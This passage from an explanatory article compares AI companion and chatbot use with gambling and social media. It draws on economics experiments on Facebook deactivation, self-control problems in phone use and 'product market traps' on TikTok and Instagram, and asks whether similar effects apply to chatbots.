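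Chance does play a part when a user asks for another version of a reply or picture, since the next one may be better. Some companion apps also have game features. Three of those examined in *Playing Games with My Heart* have relationship levels, and one of them, Paradot, awards "relationship points". Points that add up steadily are more like an airline's loyalty scheme than a jackpot, but they also give people a reason to return that is unrelated to the conversation.

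The biggest difference is how much money people can lose. Gamblers pay for each spin and can lose a month's rent in an evening. Only apps that sell tokens for pictures or calls come near that. A flat subscription protects users from such losses, but it also means they never have to stop because they've run out of money.

### Leaving social media

Social media is closer to chatbots in price and in how people use it, and economists have run the kind of experiments on it that chatbot research mostly lacks.

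Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with family and friends and partly watching television alone. They knew less about the news afterwards, and kept using Facebook less after the payments ended.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that participants' wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment, in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks, found a gain of about 0.05. These effects are about as small as the fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks, although that trial found no change in wider wellbeing.

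### Time people would rather not spend

People may use a product more than they want to even if its average effect on wellbeing is small. Allcott and colleagues tested for this directly, using the economic definition of addiction. Under that definition, using something now makes a person use more of it later, and the person keeps using more than they planned.

In 2020, researchers used an app to measure the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. That group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using social media for 12 minutes a day less than the others, so part of their earlier use had been habit.

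The researchers also let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which blocked the app when time ran out. The limits were optional, but 89 per cent used them, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would have paid $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they could stop whenever they liked.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model of how people choose and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of people and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The six apps counted as "social media" included YouTube and web browsers, so the term is loose. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and a button hidden in a menu would have much less effect.

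The other 69 per cent of the time is use that people would choose in advance, and most participants thought their phones made their lives better. Allcott and colleagues therefore separate addictive features, which people would rather be without when they plan ahead, from merely engaging ones, which make people want to allow themselves more time. This distinction is close to the endorsement test for a manufactured want, but it relies on what people do when someone offers them a limit.

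The same experiment would work on chatbots. In the MIT, British and Replika trials, researchers told people how long to chat, and Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants altogether. None of these trials let users choose a limit, so they can't show how much chatbot use people would prevent if they could. Someone who spends three hours a night with a companion might set a one-hour limit or no limit.

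The share may well differ from 31 per cent. Li and colleagues compare the two technologies step by step. A feed learns from clicks and viewing time and ranks existing posts, while a chatbot learns from what people tell it, including their worries, and can write something new in response. This could make a chatbot harder to stop using, but Li and colleagues call that a hypothesis. A chatbot is also more likely to finish the task someone came to do, so that they can leave.

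### Wishing a product did not exist

People may also use social media because everybody else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. As in the study of parents, which several of the same economists ran, the answers could lead to real payments. The table gives the average for people who used each platform:

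| Who would deactivate | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, with others on campus also asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone, themselves included, to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Students who felt trapped most often said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out, and 76 per cent of those on Instagram gave this reason. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5 per cent of students wanted a world without it.

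The number of trapped users is less certain. Judging by the payments, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would rather have the platform switched off for everyone. When the researchers asked directly whether they would prefer a world without it, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms. The participants were also students on a campus, who share more of their social lives than most adults do.

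This trap mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. Students' friends post their plans on Instagram, so a student who leaves it misses things. Replika works equally well whether or not anyone else has it, and ChatGPT is more like the maps app in that respect. The exception is competition at school and work, where the parents' answers show the same pattern of paying for something they would prefer nobody used.

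AI companions and assistants could still affect people who don't use them. If Zhao and colleagues are right that AI replaces small exchanges between people, a woman who never uses a chatbot may no longer get calls from her sister asking for recipes. She might then try a chatbot herself, for company. Nobody seems to have measured this, but the campus experiment could be adapted to do so by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI on their own, and how much they would pay for their friends and family to give it up too.
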